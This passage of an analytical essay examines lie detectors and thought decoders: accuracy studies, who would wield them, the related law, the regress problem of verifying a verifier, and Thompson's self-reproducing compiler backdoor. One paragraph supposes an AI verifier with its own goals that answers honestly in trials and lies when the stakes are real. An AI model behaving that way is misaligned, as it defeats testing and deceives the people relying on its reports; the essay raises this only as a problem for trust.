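An employer who wants to apply a published figure to new people can adjust for a different base rate with Bayes' rule. The employer can't make a similar adjustment if the error rates change because the new people are more frightened or better at beating the test. Researchers have to measure those rates again on people like the ones the employer will test, with similar questions and stakes, and should include liars who have practised.

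Before measuring a machine's accuracy, researchers have to define what counts as a lie and set the threshold. Whoever scores the results must not know who is guilty, and the researchers have to report every inconclusive result. If an employer plans to retest people who fail, the researchers have to retest participants who fail too.

The hardest requirement is to learn the truth about everyone, including those who passed, without relying on the test. The National Research Council suggested that an agency could file the results without acting on them and wait until it had found out by other means who was guilty. It also suggested training actors to lie or tell the truth and sending them to be tested among genuine applicants for sensitive jobs. Researchers would then know who was lying in a realistic setting, although the actors wouldn't be risking their careers. The council found no field experiments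 on the polygraph's accuracy in the literature.

A study also has to be large to support a very low false positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers need to test about 3,000 honest people without a single false alarm. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 5% chance that all 3,000 would pass. In the laboratory studies that the National Research Council reviewed, the median sample was 48 people, including liars.

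A parliament could not run an accuracy study on foreign ministers, because there are too few of them and the researchers would first have to find out, without the machine, which ones had made secret agreements.

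## Who would be tested, and who would hold the machine

Suppose somebody solves these problems and builds a verifier that catches every conscious lie and never flags an honest statement. Whether it would make the world better depends largely on who has to wear it and who gets to ask the questions.

### The case for building it

Harris wanted such a machine because so much harm depends on lies. Adulterers, fraudsters, murderers and terrorists all need other people to believe false things, and Harris suggests that deception may be a worse enemy of human cooperation than violence. He imagines "zones of obligatory candor", such as courtrooms and press conferences, where everyone assumes a machine is checking for lies. He thinks people would hardly miss the freedom to lie there, just as they hardly miss the freedom to take off their trousers in a restaurant.

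Some defenders of mind-reading would use it to screen candidates for powerful posts. A candidate would have to say what he intends to do and whether he has motives the public ought to know about. The man with the rural clinics would pass, because he has deceived himself. But the machine would stop a candidate who knows that a mining company is paying him, a fact that voters often have no way to find out.

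A verifier could also free people who were wrongly convicted. A man convicted of robbery because a witness picked the wrong face could say "I wasn't there", and the court would know that he believed it. A reader replying to an essay by the blogger Nicholas Decker makes this argument, and expects voluntary lie detection to benefit the honest and powerless most. That is plausible in this case, because a rich defendant can hire investigators while a poor one may have only his word.

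Strangers could also make deals more easily. The economist David Friedman, who wrote a fantasy novel in which some mages can detect lies, considers how a cheap detector would affect companies. A buyer still wouldn't know whether a supplier's parts were good, but would know whether the supplier thought so. Inside a company, staff could no longer lie to their managers. Buying from outsiders and managing employees would both become cheaper, so Friedman can't tell whether companies would grow or shrink, but he expects society to be richer. For evidence, he suggests studying societies such as the Comanche, some of whom believed that anyone who broke a certain kind of oath would die.

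Bashkansky's case for joining Conduit is about directing AI. She had worked on alignment and model safety at OpenAI, and Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text* quotes her as liking a future in which AI "directly empowers humans rather than replacing us". In the 2027 morning she describes, her headband sends decoded thoughts to an AI agent every ten seconds, even while she makes coffee and half thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. Anyone who wanted to know what she thought of her employer would also be interested in a device that can do this.

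### The case against

In *Don't Build Mindreading*, Keller asks people not to build, fund or supply data to this technology, because dictators would gain the most from it. A dictator can punish some rebels but not everyone at once, so he is safer when his opponents don't know how many of them there are.

Suppose 600 of an army's 1,000 officers would refuse to fire on a crowd if they knew that most of their colleagues would refuse too. None dares to ask, so all 1,000 appear loyal. One public refusal might be enough to make the others refuse. But if the dictator tests his officers every morning, he can identify the 600 before they find one another, and replace them a few at a time. Keller expects the test to be dull. Officials would already be wearing the headband for work, and they would answer a short quiz on the leader's doctrine as if it were staff training.

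Decker argues that a regime would only need to test the loyalty of its security services, not of the public. Authoritarian states can already suppress crowds, and they fall when the people with guns refuse to shoot or turn against the leader. To prevent this, rulers make their security services watch one another, which is costly and imperfect. A loyalty test would work better. Decker thinks the polygraph's poor performance in screening American officials has been a protection.

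The machine would also expose people who lie to protect others. Keller's main example is Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews during the Holocaust by lying to Nazi officials, bribing them and buying food for his workers on the black market. The authorities investigated him and caught some of the people he was bribing. With a working verifier, they could have asked him what he was doing. Harris counts genocide among the evils that lies sustain, and he is right that its organisers lie too, but only Schindler's investigators had the power to force the other side to wear the machine.

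Decker also worries about democracies. He says that British police arrest and question 12,000 people a year over online messages that might cause annoyance or anxiety, and he doubts that a society willing to do this would tolerate a stranger's passing sexual thought about a relative. This objection applies to thought decoding in particular, because a decoder could pick up a thought that its owner finds repellent and never meant to express, whereas a lie detector checks an answer somebody has chosen to give. Someone could therefore favour lie detectors and oppose decoders, although research on either might help people build the other.

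### Testing the asymmetry

Keller calls mind-reading an "asymmetric technology" because it helps people who rule without consent more than it helps anyone else. Keller argues in part that detecting disloyalty is worth little to people who enjoy working together. That is true of friends, but most cooperation is between people who hardly know each other. A small manufacturer who must pay a foreign supplier in advance would gain a lot from knowing that the supplier means to deliver. Keller therefore understates what free societies would gain, though a dictator might still gain more.

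The argument also assumes that dictators have something to fear now. One objection is that a modern state can already cut off its opponents' communications, so a popular revolt has little chance with or without mind-reading. Even if that is true, the machine would still protect dictators from their own officers, which is why Decker's version of the argument is stronger than one about mass surveillance.

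A dictator could use the machine to tell plotters from loyal officers, since both will swear loyalty if threatened. That is one answer to the reader who replied to Decker, who asks why a dictator would care about lie detection when he can already coerce people without knowing the truth. The machine would also make torture more useful. Friedman points out that torturers could check what a prisoner told them, and that the public might object less if the authorities could say that an innocent suspect only has to say he is innocent.

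A dictator could use even a bad machine, such as the one that wrongly flagged 999 honest employees while catching nine liars. No ordinary employer could dismiss 1,008 people to get rid of nine, but a dictator might send that many officers to remote garrisons. The loyal ones would then have a grievance, but he could still act at an error rate that would make the machine useless to a court that cares about the innocent.

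Self-deception also favours a leader who tests his officers. A candidate who deceives himself can defeat a test set by voters, but an officer who talks himself into loving the leader in order to pass gives the leader roughly what he wanted.

Keller also argues that nobody can build the technology for good uses alone, because trained staff, datasets and suppliers spread the ability to everyone. Keller says IBM's policing software, for example, was used in the repression in Xinjiang even though the company tried to stop its distribution. Some defenders reply that mind-reading is coming anyway, so it is better to develop it openly and give people time to prepare. Keller answers that the date isn't fixed and that delay is worth more when the world is changing quickly. The defenders' plan helps only people who are free to resist once warned, and the people of Xinjiang were not.

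The most important reply is that voters could use the machine on their rulers. A candidate in a competitive election has a reason to agree to a test. But a sitting president can say that a test might expose military secrets, or offer to take one on a machine that his own staff have adjusted. Officials would probably also write the questions, and might ask a civil servant about loyalty more readily than about bribes. Even if a leader failed a test in public, it might not matter, because supporters who have forgiven his known lies can decide that the machine is biased.

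The asymmetry is therefore real, but it comes mostly from power that people have before the machine exists. Whoever can punish another person for refusing the test gets to ask the questions. Voters can do that to a candidate, and a parliament can sometimes do it to a minister, but nobody can do it to a secure dictator. The machine would increase this advantage and make it much harder to reverse.

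### When refusing looks like guilt

Punishment may not be necessary. Hanson's *A World Without Lies* (2009), a short reply to Harris, argues that cheap detector caps would change a great deal even if they were clumsy and obvious, because "by refusing to put one on you'd be admitting you expected to lie". Asking someone to wear a cap would also mean admitting that you distrust them, but Hanson notes that people already admit this all the time.

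Suppose 100 candidates for public office all deny taking bribes, and 20 of them are lying. Any candidate may refuse the test. If the test is perfect, the 80 honest candidates accept because they can clear their names, and the 20 liars refuse because they would fail. Voters can work this out, so they treat a refusal as a confession. Even though no law requires the test, a candidate who wants to win effectively has to take it.

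The argument depends on honest people accepting. The table shows what happens when some of them don't.

| Situation | Honest candidates who refuse | Liars who refuse | Share of refusers who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, all honest candidates accept | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Perfect test, 8 honest candidates refuse on principle | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| Test with errors, 8 more honest candidates refuse for fear of a false result, 5 liars take a chance | 16 | 15 | 48% |
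| Test with errors, half of the honest candidates refuse, 5 liars take a chance | 40 | 15 | 27% |

In the last row, a refusal barely raises the suspicion that voters should have had from the start, which was 20%.

Errors alone weaken the argument less than one might expect. Suppose the test in the third row catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest candidates. Of the 64 honest candidates and 5 liars who take it, about 58 pass, and fewer than 1% of those are lying. An honest candidate who takes the test therefore has a 90% chance of ending up almost free of suspicion, while voters would think a candidate who refuses is as likely as not to be a liar. Only a candidate who thinks failing would be far more damaging than refusing, or who expects to be unusually nervous, has a good selfish reason to refuse.

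Refusal on principle weakens the argument more, especially when liars are rare. In the example of 10,000 employees, ten are passing on secrets. If just 1% of the honest employees refuse because they think their minds are private, about 100 honest people refuse. Even if all ten liars join them, only about 9% of the refusers are liars. People who object to testing could protect one another by refusing together, and the protection would grow with their number. But each of them would have to give up an individual advantage, and an applicant competing for a job she badly needs might soon agree to be tested.

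### What people did with an imperfect detector

In all these examples, voters and employers weigh the result sensibly. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested what people do when they can consult a real but rather poor detector. They paid 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. After removing bad answers, they had 1,536 statements, which they used to train and test a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model. It judged 67% of the statements held back from training correctly, catching 81% of the lies but clearing only 53% of the true statements.

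Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read a single statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies, and earned £0.50 for a correct verdict. An author whom the judge accused of lying could lose the bonus. The researchers divided the judges at random into four groups of 510:

| Group | What the judges could do | Share who accused the author of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Judge without the classifier | 19% |
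| Forced | Judge after seeing its verdict | 30% |
| Blocked | Pay £0.05 for its verdict, then learn it was unavailable and get the money back | 23% overall, 28% of those who asked |
| Choice | Pay £0.05 for its verdict and receive it | 32% overall, 58% of those who paid |

Judges in the baseline group accused 19% of authors, while those who chose to use the classifier accused 58%. But only 31% of the choice group, about 160 people, paid to use it, and they might have been more suspicious to begin with. In the blocked group, judges who asked for a verdict but didn't get one accused 28% of authors, not significantly more than those who hadn't asked. The fairer comparison is therefore between 28% and 58%, which is still a doubling.

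The paying judges mostly followed the classifier's verdicts. When it labelled a statement a lie, 85% of them made the accusation, compared with 40% of the judges who had received the same verdict without asking for it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine lets people shift responsibility for an accusation. Their data give this only weak support, because judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to want the classifier's help. Judges who thought the classifier was better than they were at spotting lies were more likely to ask for its verdict.

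More accusations are not necessarily worse, because half the statements were lies and the baseline judges accused far too few people. Their verdicts were right only 46% of the time. The choice group as a whole accused many more people but was right just 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The forced group did somewhat better, at 56%.

The same classifier would do more harm outside the experiment. With half the statements false, 63% of its accusations were correct. If only 5% of statements were false and its error rates stayed the same, about 8% of its accusations would be correct. Most of the people accused by someone who treated its verdicts as these judges did would be honest. The judges were assessing strangers' weekend plans, though, and might have been more careful with a colleague whose job was at stake. The researchers also note that a price other than five pence could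 change who uses such a tool and how closely they follow it.

### What the law allows

Some legal limits on lie detectors exist because the machines are unreliable, and those limits would end if somebody built a reliable one. Others protect the person being tested whether or not the machine works.

In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), an American federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude brain-scan evidence, mostly because of doubts about its reliability. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for health care fraud, wanted the jury to hear that scans by the company Cephos showed he was telling the truth when he denied intending to cheat. He had taken the scans without telling the prosecutors, so he could have kept a bad result to himself. One of the three scans indicated deception, which Cephos's founder put down to tiredness, and a further scan then went in Semrau's favour. The founder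 also admitted that he couldn't say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, and nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. A defendant tested with a proven verifier in front of both sides would have a much better case for admitting the result.

India's Supreme Court objected on constitutional grounds in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), which covered BEOS-type brain tests. It held that forcing anyone to undergo such a test, a polygraph or questioning under a "truth serum" violates the right against self-incrimination and intrudes on personal liberty. Greater accuracy would not remove that objection. A suspect may volunteer after speaking to a lawyer and giving consent before a magistrate. Even then, the result itself is not evidence, but a court may consider what the police find because of it, such as a stolen necklace.

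Harris expects the equivalent American protection, the Fifth Amendment, to give way, since US courts already let the police compel suspects to provide blood and saliva. But when the Supreme Court allowed compelled blood tests in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), it singled out lie detectors as a likely exception, because they may measure the body to obtain what is really testimony. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the court also barred prosecutors from telling jurors to treat a defendant's silence as evidence of guilt. Prosecutors would therefore have trouble using Hanson's refusal argument in an American criminal trial, although voters and newspapers could make it freely.

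Congress blocked the same inference in the workplace. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require or even request a lie detector test, or to punish a worker who refuses one. It covers polygraphs and any similar device used to judge honesty. It exempts some security firms and drug companies, as well as employers investigating a specific loss who reasonably suspect a worker with access to the missing property. Even in such an investigation, the employer can't dismiss the worker on the test result or refusal alone. The Act doesn't apply to federal, state or local government employers, so it leaves out the organisations Decker worries about most.

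The European Union's AI Act regulates the machines more directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance extends the ban to job applicants. An employer who used such a system to look for fear in an applicant's face would probably break the law, even if the stated purpose was to find liars. A program that judged only the wording of an application would not be covered, because text is not biometric data.

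The Act permits police, border and asylum authorities to use AI systems as "polygraphs or similar tools" where other laws allow it, but classes these systems as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and state how accurate the systems are. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for tools of this kind is 2 December 2027. Even then, makers will normally carry out the required assessment themselves, and no outside body will check the result.

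## The regress argument: who verifies the verifier

A minister who agrees to take a lie-detector test has to trust whoever runs it. A commenter on Hanson's 2009 post about cheap detector caps raised this problem. A cap that detected lies would probably also detect anxiety, surprise and inattention, the commenter argued, and the interrogator might secretly read those signals. The person being questioned could ask the interrogator to put the cap on first and promise that it reports only lies. But the interrogator might secretly switch it off while wearing it, then switch it back on for the other person.

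Suppose the foreign minister tries this anyway. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the committee's examiner means to cheat. The examiner puts on the hat and promises to play fair, and the light stays green. An honest examiner would get a green light by telling the truth, and a cheat would get one by switching the hat off. The minister would see green either way, so she should still put the chance of cheating at 10%. Hanson replied that people would want standardised technology that is easy to check for tampering. But the minister would also need a reason to trust whoever did the checking.

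### Inaccurate, switched off or lying

The minister might doubt a verdict because the device is inaccurate. A good accuracy study can reduce that doubt, though it is hard to carry out.

She might instead doubt the examiner. Such a study doesn't help here, because the hat could pass every laboratory test and the examiner could still switch it off on the day of the hearing. Halperin's inventor did something similar when he programmed an otherwise flawless machine to ignore his own lies. People build lie detectors to answer questions like whether an examiner is honest, so a second hat could be used to test the examiner, but that would require a second examiner.

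If the verifier is an AI system with goals of its own, the minister also has to ask whether it is lying. It might work out that she is honest and report that she isn't, because that suits its goals. If it can tell a trial from a real hearing, it could answer accurately in every trial and lie only when the answer matters. A fuel gauge can be wrong, but it can't deceive anyone on purpose. Making the system better at reading minds wouldn't help, since it could still misreport what it found.

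### The argument in four premises

These doubts lead to an argument that nobody should rely on any verifier at all:

1. A person may rely on a verdict only if she is justified in trusting the verifier.
2. She is justified in trusting a verifier only if someone or something has checked it and she may rely on the result of that check.
3. A verifier cannot vouch for itself, either directly or through others whose trustworthiness depends on it.
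4. A chain of checks cannot go on for ever.

Therefore, nobody may rely on any verdict.

Suppose an inspector checks the examiner's hat. His report is also a verdict, so the minister needs someone, perhaps an auditor, to check the inspector, and then someone to check the auditor. If the auditor's only credential is that the examiner's hat once cleared him, the chain is circular, which premise 3 rules out. If the chain never ends, it violates premise 4. If it stops at an auditor nobody has checked, by premise 2 the minister isn't justified in trusting him or anyone whose trustworthiness rests on his word.

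The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. But it is very hard to accept, because the reasoning is not specific to lies. Similar premises would stop people from relying on a thermometer, a newspaper or their own eyesight. A committee member who used the argument to dismiss the hat would also have to dismiss a signed copy of the secret agreement, since she would need her eyes to read it.

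### The problem of the criterion

The Pyrrhonians, a school of ancient Greek sceptics, used similar reasoning against claims to knowledge in general. Someone who defends a claim has to give a reason, and then a reason for that reason. The reasons either never end, go round in a circle, or stop at an unsupported assumption. The regress argument rules out the same three options for verifiers.

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, discusses a closely related puzzle. To say what we know, we need a way of telling knowledge from error, but to find out whether that method works, we need to know already which of our beliefs count as knowledge. Chisholm remarks on "how unappealing, in the end, each of the possible solutions is". People who study lie detection face the same puzzle, because they want a detector to tell them which statements are lies but can't tell whether it works until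 they know which statements are lies.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Roderick M. Chisholm* names three responses: scepticism, methodism and particularism. A sceptic gives up on both questions. A methodist starts with a method and accepts its results, like a polygraph examiner who reasons that liars are afraid and so treats anyone who shows fear as a liar. A particularist starts with particular things she knows and judges methods by them. A researcher is a particularist if she hands out playing cards, tells people when to lie about them and counts how many of the lies a scanner catches.

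Chisholm chose particularism, and for lie detection it is clearly better. Theories about how liars must feel have a poor record, while the researcher can be quite sure which card she handed out. But her certainty depends on her eyesight and memory. A particularist lets her trust them unless something about the occasion gives her reason to doubt them, and this already conflicts with premise 2's demand for a prior check.

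### Whether hearers must check speakers

People routinely ignore that demand. When a stranger says that the train leaves from platform 4, the traveller walks to platform 4. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought this was reasonable. Alston (1986) explains in *Epistemic Circularity* that Reid counted testimony among the basic sources of belief, alongside perception, introspection, memory and reasoning. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. The contemporary philosopher Tyler Burge defends a similar principle: a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it.

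A child who had to verify her parents before believing them would never learn enough to do the checking, which is a good reason to think that some trust has to come first. But we are entitled to trust without checking only until we have a reason for doubt, and the committee began its inquiry because it had such a reason.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker thinks that trusting by default makes people gullible. Graham sets out her argument in *Deception detection research*. Lies are common, she reasons, and most liars know they are breaking a rule and fear being caught. Their guilt and fear show in their manner, and ordinary hearers can notice the signs. A responsible hearer therefore has to monitor speakers for signs of insincerity, even if she does so without thinking about it.

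If hearers had this ability, they could escape the regress. The minister could see that the examiner was sincere, much as she sees that the hat is grey. Her trust would then rest on a check, as premise 2 requires, but not on the word of another person who needed checking. Fricker wanted monitoring to give hearers a reason to believe a speaker without already assuming that the speaker is trustworthy.

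People are right only about 54% of the time when they judge whether someone is lying. Fricker replied that laboratory lies may be too tame to count, because a real deceiver acts in bad faith and for her own gain, and fears discovery. Graham points to experiments by the communication researcher Timothy Levine that meet these conditions. Students played a trivia game for money with a partner who secretly worked for Levine. When the person running the game left the room, the partner pointed out a folder containing the answers and suggested looking inside. Later, an interviewer asked the students whether they had cheated.

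Of the 126 students in the first version, 30 cheated, and 18 of them denied it. Nobody had told them to lie, and they believed they had cheated on a federally funded study. Levine then showed 27 recordings to 127 other students, who correctly judged 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones.

So they called 53% of the dishonest denials lies, but also 44% of the honest ones. In the original game, 96 students honestly denied cheating and 18 lied, so about 16% of the denials were lies. At those error rates, a hearer who thought a student was lying should have raised their estimate of the chance of a lie only from 16% to 18%. So the minister would learn almost as little from the examiner's face as from the green light.

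Levine found that people judge honesty largely by demeanour. Someone who is relaxed, friendly and confident seems more honest than someone who fidgets and hesitates, regardless of who is telling the truth. Graham suggests that people with an honest demeanour may also lie more often, because they learn that they can get away with it. If so, an examiner who makes a living by cheating will probably look trustworthy.

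Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) are more optimistic about hearers, and propose that people detect lies without being aware of it. In their view, signs of deception trigger a threat response, but the information stays mostly out of consciousness until the harm of being deceived outweighs the harm of showing distrust. This could steer people away from liars even though they do badly when a researcher asks them to judge who is lying. But it would be little use to the minister, who has to decide whether to put on the hat and can't consult a warning she isn't aware of.

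Fricker also points out that hearers have other evidence. A shop assistant has no obvious reason to lie about whether a shoe is in stock, and a friend may have a long record of telling the truth. Street similarly describes hearers as adapting to whatever information they have and making informed judgments when a speaker's behaviour reveals little. Graham accepts that such evidence is often good but notes that much of it comes from other people's testimony. The minister might know about the examiner's record only because the committee's clerk told her, and then she has to decide whether to trust the clerk.

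People do catch liars, but usually later and by other means. In one survey that Graham describes, 194 students recalled a lie someone had told them and how they found out. Of their answers, 32% cited information from a third party, 18% physical evidence, 14% a confession, and 31% a combination of methods. Only 2% depended on how the liar had behaved. The survey couldn't include undiscovered lies, and the researchers warned against putting much weight on the exact percentages. Still, it suggests that people mostly trust first and discover lies afterwards, the reverse of the order in premise 2.

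Trusting people by default works fairly well in daily life because most people rarely lie. Surveys that ask people to count their lies usually find an average of one or two a day, but a small number of prolific liars raise the average. Fricker's argument depends on lying being common enough to make unmonitored trust dangerous, so Graham's position is stronger for ordinary conversation. The surveys don't justify the minister trusting the examiner by default, because they cover mostly white lies and small talk, and an examiner whose political allies want the minister gone has a much stronger motive to deceive than a stranger at a railway station.

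### Circles that nobody can avoid

Premise 3, that a verifier can't verify itself, looks like common sense. Reid thought it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he would say yes either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that Reid saw the same flaw in any attempt to prove a source of belief reliable by trusting that source.

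Yet people can't check their own senses without relying on them. Alston asks how he could check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. He could look for himself or take a photograph, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. If another instrument reads the photograph, somebody has to read the instrument. Suppose he checks a large sample of beliefs in this way, finds that 97% were true and concludes that perception is reliable. He needed perception to establish every one of his premises, even though his conclusion isn't among them. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

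He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. Perception, memory, introspection and reasoning all plausibly qualify. If premise 3 rules out circular support even for these, nobody could show that eyesight is reliable, and the laboratory tests of lie detectors would be worthless too.

Alston argues that the goldfinch argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her simply because she seems to see one and has no strong reason to doubt it. She doesn't first have to justify the claim that perception is reliable, so she can use what she sees as evidence for that claim. He admits that the argument would never persuade someone who really doubted her eyesight, because she would doubt the premises as well.

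Alston's defence of this view also gives the best argument against premise 2. Suppose a working lie detector isn't enough to justify the committee in believing its verdict, and the committee also needs a justified belief that the detector is reliable, perhaps from a certificate. By the same reasoning, the committee would need a second certificate for the first, a third for the second, and so on without end. If it may stop somewhere, Alston asks "why not at the outset?", with only the detector.

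His question has no good answer for eyesight, because nobody has a better place to stop checking, but it does have one for a lie detector. The committee can refuse to trust the hat until researchers have tested it on known lies, and then stop checking at a researcher's memory of which card she handed out. Her memory is fallible, but it has a much better record than the hat, and she can consult it without the hat. So a lie detector isn't a basic source in Alston's sense, and his defence of unavoidable circles doesn't justify circular support that people could avoid.

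### A detector that scores its own record

Allowing any circular support can make reliability far too easy to establish. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated this with a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge works well, but she has never checked it. Titelbaum stresses in *Tell Me You Love Me* that she has no justification for believing either that the gauge is reliable or that it isn't.

One morning, the gauge points to full. Roxanne believes the tank is full because she always believes the gauge. She compares the reading with her belief about the tank and infers that the gauge is right. She does the same with every other reading. After a few weeks she has a long list of correct readings and no errors, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

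Her conclusion is true, but she hasn't tested the gauge. The example is awkward for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source. The gauge and her eyesight are reliable, and generalising from many cases normally is too. By that standard, each step is justified, so Roxanne knows that the gauge works.

A company could sell a lie detector on the same basis. Suppose it records 100 statements, 20 of which are lies, but nobody at the company knows which. The detector judges each statement. The company has no other way to tell which are lies, so it scores the detector's verdicts against those same verdicts. The table shows the score that each of four very different devices would get.

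| Device | Lies caught, out of 20 | Verdicts that are correct, out of 100 | Correct according to the device's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest statements | 18 | 90 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin for each statement | About 10 | About 50 | 100 |
| Is switched off and flags nothing | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Is the first device with its verdicts reversed | 2 | 10 | 100 |

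All four devices get full marks, so the score is no evidence that the company built the first rather than one of the others. The minister's green light has the same defect, because she would have seen it whether or not the examiner was cheating. A longer record wouldn't help, since the coin would also score a million out of a million.

The philosopher Stewart Cohen argues that any theory faces this problem if it lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Requiring them to know this first would stop Roxanne and the company, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this leads back to the problem of the criterion. The requirement is in effect premise 2, so someone who rejects premise 2 to escape scepticism seems unable to object to the company's record.

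Some philosophers have tried to defend Roxanne's method as a way of gaining knowledge, but Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, argues that recent attempts fail. Others say that a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Roxanne fails this test, because she would have trusted a broken gauge too. But some ordinary knowledge based on past experience seems to fail it as well, so philosophers have no agreed explanation of what Roxanne does wrong.

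The committee doesn't need one, because it can ignore any test that would have given the same result however bad the detector was, without requiring every source to be checked before use. This leaves a more limited version of Premise 3, that a detector's own record can't establish that the detector is accurate.

A detector's verdicts can still reveal some of its faults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the idea that people would notice if their eyesight went wrong at random, because they would keep seeing contradictory things. Researchers could similarly run ten recordings through a detector twice. Coin flips would produce the same ten verdicts both times only about once in a thousand attempts, so if a detector repeats its verdicts, they probably aren't random. But the switched-off hat and the reversed detector would also repeat theirs. A second detector from another manufacturer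 might expose them by disagreeing, provided the two didn't share a fault.

### The premise to give up

Premise 2 is the weakest of the four. It sets a standard that not even eyesight can meet, and its defenders would have to rely on unchecked memory and reasoning to argue for it. Premise 1 is hard to deny, because it leaves open where the justification for trusting a verifier comes from. The limited form of premise 3 is sound for lie detectors. A few philosophers think that an endless series of reasons could justify a belief, which would challenge premise 4, but a parliament has only a finite number of inspectors.

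The argument also treats trust as all or nothing, when a check by someone nobody has checked can still be useful. Suppose an inspector examines the hat before the minister's test. An honest inspector passes every honest examiner and catches nine cheats out of ten, while a corrupt one passes everybody. The minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the examiner is cheating. If she is certain that the inspector is honest and he passes the hat, that should drop to about 1%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the inspector is corrupt, it should still drop to about 2%. Her doubt about the inspector makes his check less valuable, but she can still learn from it without having someone inspect him first.

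Bayes' rule lets her calculate how far to revise her suspicion, but no check gave her the two figures of 10% that she began with. If she thinks the examiner hired the inspector to approve the hat whatever he found, his report is worthless and her suspicion should stay at 10%.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such starting points to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. Crispin Wright, developing this idea, holds that people are entitled to accept some things without evidence, because otherwise they could never inquire into anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Duncan Pritchard's objection that this is only a practical defence. For example, a committee with a Friday deadline may have to rely on somebody, but the deadline is not evidence that this person is honest.

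Giving up premise 2 also doesn't tell anyone which verifiers deserve trust. In a later book, Alston conceded that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its users could use its track record to show this, just as people can with eyesight. He wrote that someone who wants to know which source to believe is then getting "a stone instead of bread".

Two committee members could both reject premise 2 and still reach opposite conclusions. One has worked with the minister for 20 years and trusts her word. The other has never met her but trusts the laboratory that built the hat. When the minister denies the agreement and the light turns red, the first concludes that the hat is faulty or that someone has tampered with it, and the second concludes that the minister lied.

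## Ways to make a verifier checkable

Two committee members who disagree about whether to trust the hat or the minister can make progress without a theory of knowledge by looking for an arrangement in which each of them has to take less on trust. Mathematicians, programmers and economists have all faced some version of the regress, and their methods work well in their own fields but less well for checking what somebody believes.

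### Trusting less of the machine

The trusted base of a checking system is the part that people rely on without a further check. A fault there can invalidate everything that depends on it, so it helps to keep that part small. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. The program may be long, badly written or the work of a fraud. But if it also prints "83 × 97", anyone can check the answer by multiplying, so the user has to trust only her own arithmetic and not the program.

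A formal proof in mathematics is a list of statements, each of which is either an agreed starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding a proof may take an enormous search by a program that nobody fully understands, but a proof checker only has to confirm each step, and its core can be short enough for a few experts to read in full. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used a proof checker called Coq to confirm the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Some mathematicians had been uneasy about the original 1976 proof because it relied on computer calculations too long to check by hand.

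A proof checker can't show the committee whether the minister is honest, because "she believes there is no agreement" doesn't follow from any mathematical assumptions. Somebody would have to add a premise that connects the recording to the belief, such as "whenever this pattern appears, the speaker believes that what she says is false". The checker could then confirm that the verdict follows from the premise, but only experiments can show whether the premise is true.

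The method could still help check the parts of the system around the verdict. Engineers might prove that the hat's light turns red whenever the score passes the threshold, and that nobody can switch the hat off without leaving a record. These proofs would address one of the minister's worries, provided the hat on her head runs the software the engineers examined.

### When the source code is clean

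Reading a verifier's source code is not enough to establish what the verifier does. A program called a compiler translates the source code into the executable file that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how the executable can do something that appears nowhere in the source.

Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, started with a harmless example. The C compiler was written in C, so an existing version had to compile each new one. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, he wrote the character's code, 11, into the compiler's source. Once he had compiled that version, he could replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the executable already contained the number. Every later compiler would handle the symbol correctly, although its source no longer mentioned 11.

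A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added code to accept either the user's password or one he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which caused the compiler to insert both alterations into the new compiler whenever it translated its own source. He could compile this version once and then remove both alterations from the source, and the login program would keep its back door "with no trace in source anywhere".

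Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from a program they have no reason to trust. He added that he could have attacked a lower layer of the computer, where the trick would be even harder to find. Halperin's inventor could likewise have published the truth machine's source code and still kept his secret override.

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a way to detect the attack, using a second compiler from an independent source. Suppose a programmer suspects compiler A and also has compiler B, which different people built. She works in two steps:

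1. She uses B to translate A's source code. The result is a new compiler. Its file differs from A's executable, because B translates in its own way, but it should behave as A's source says.
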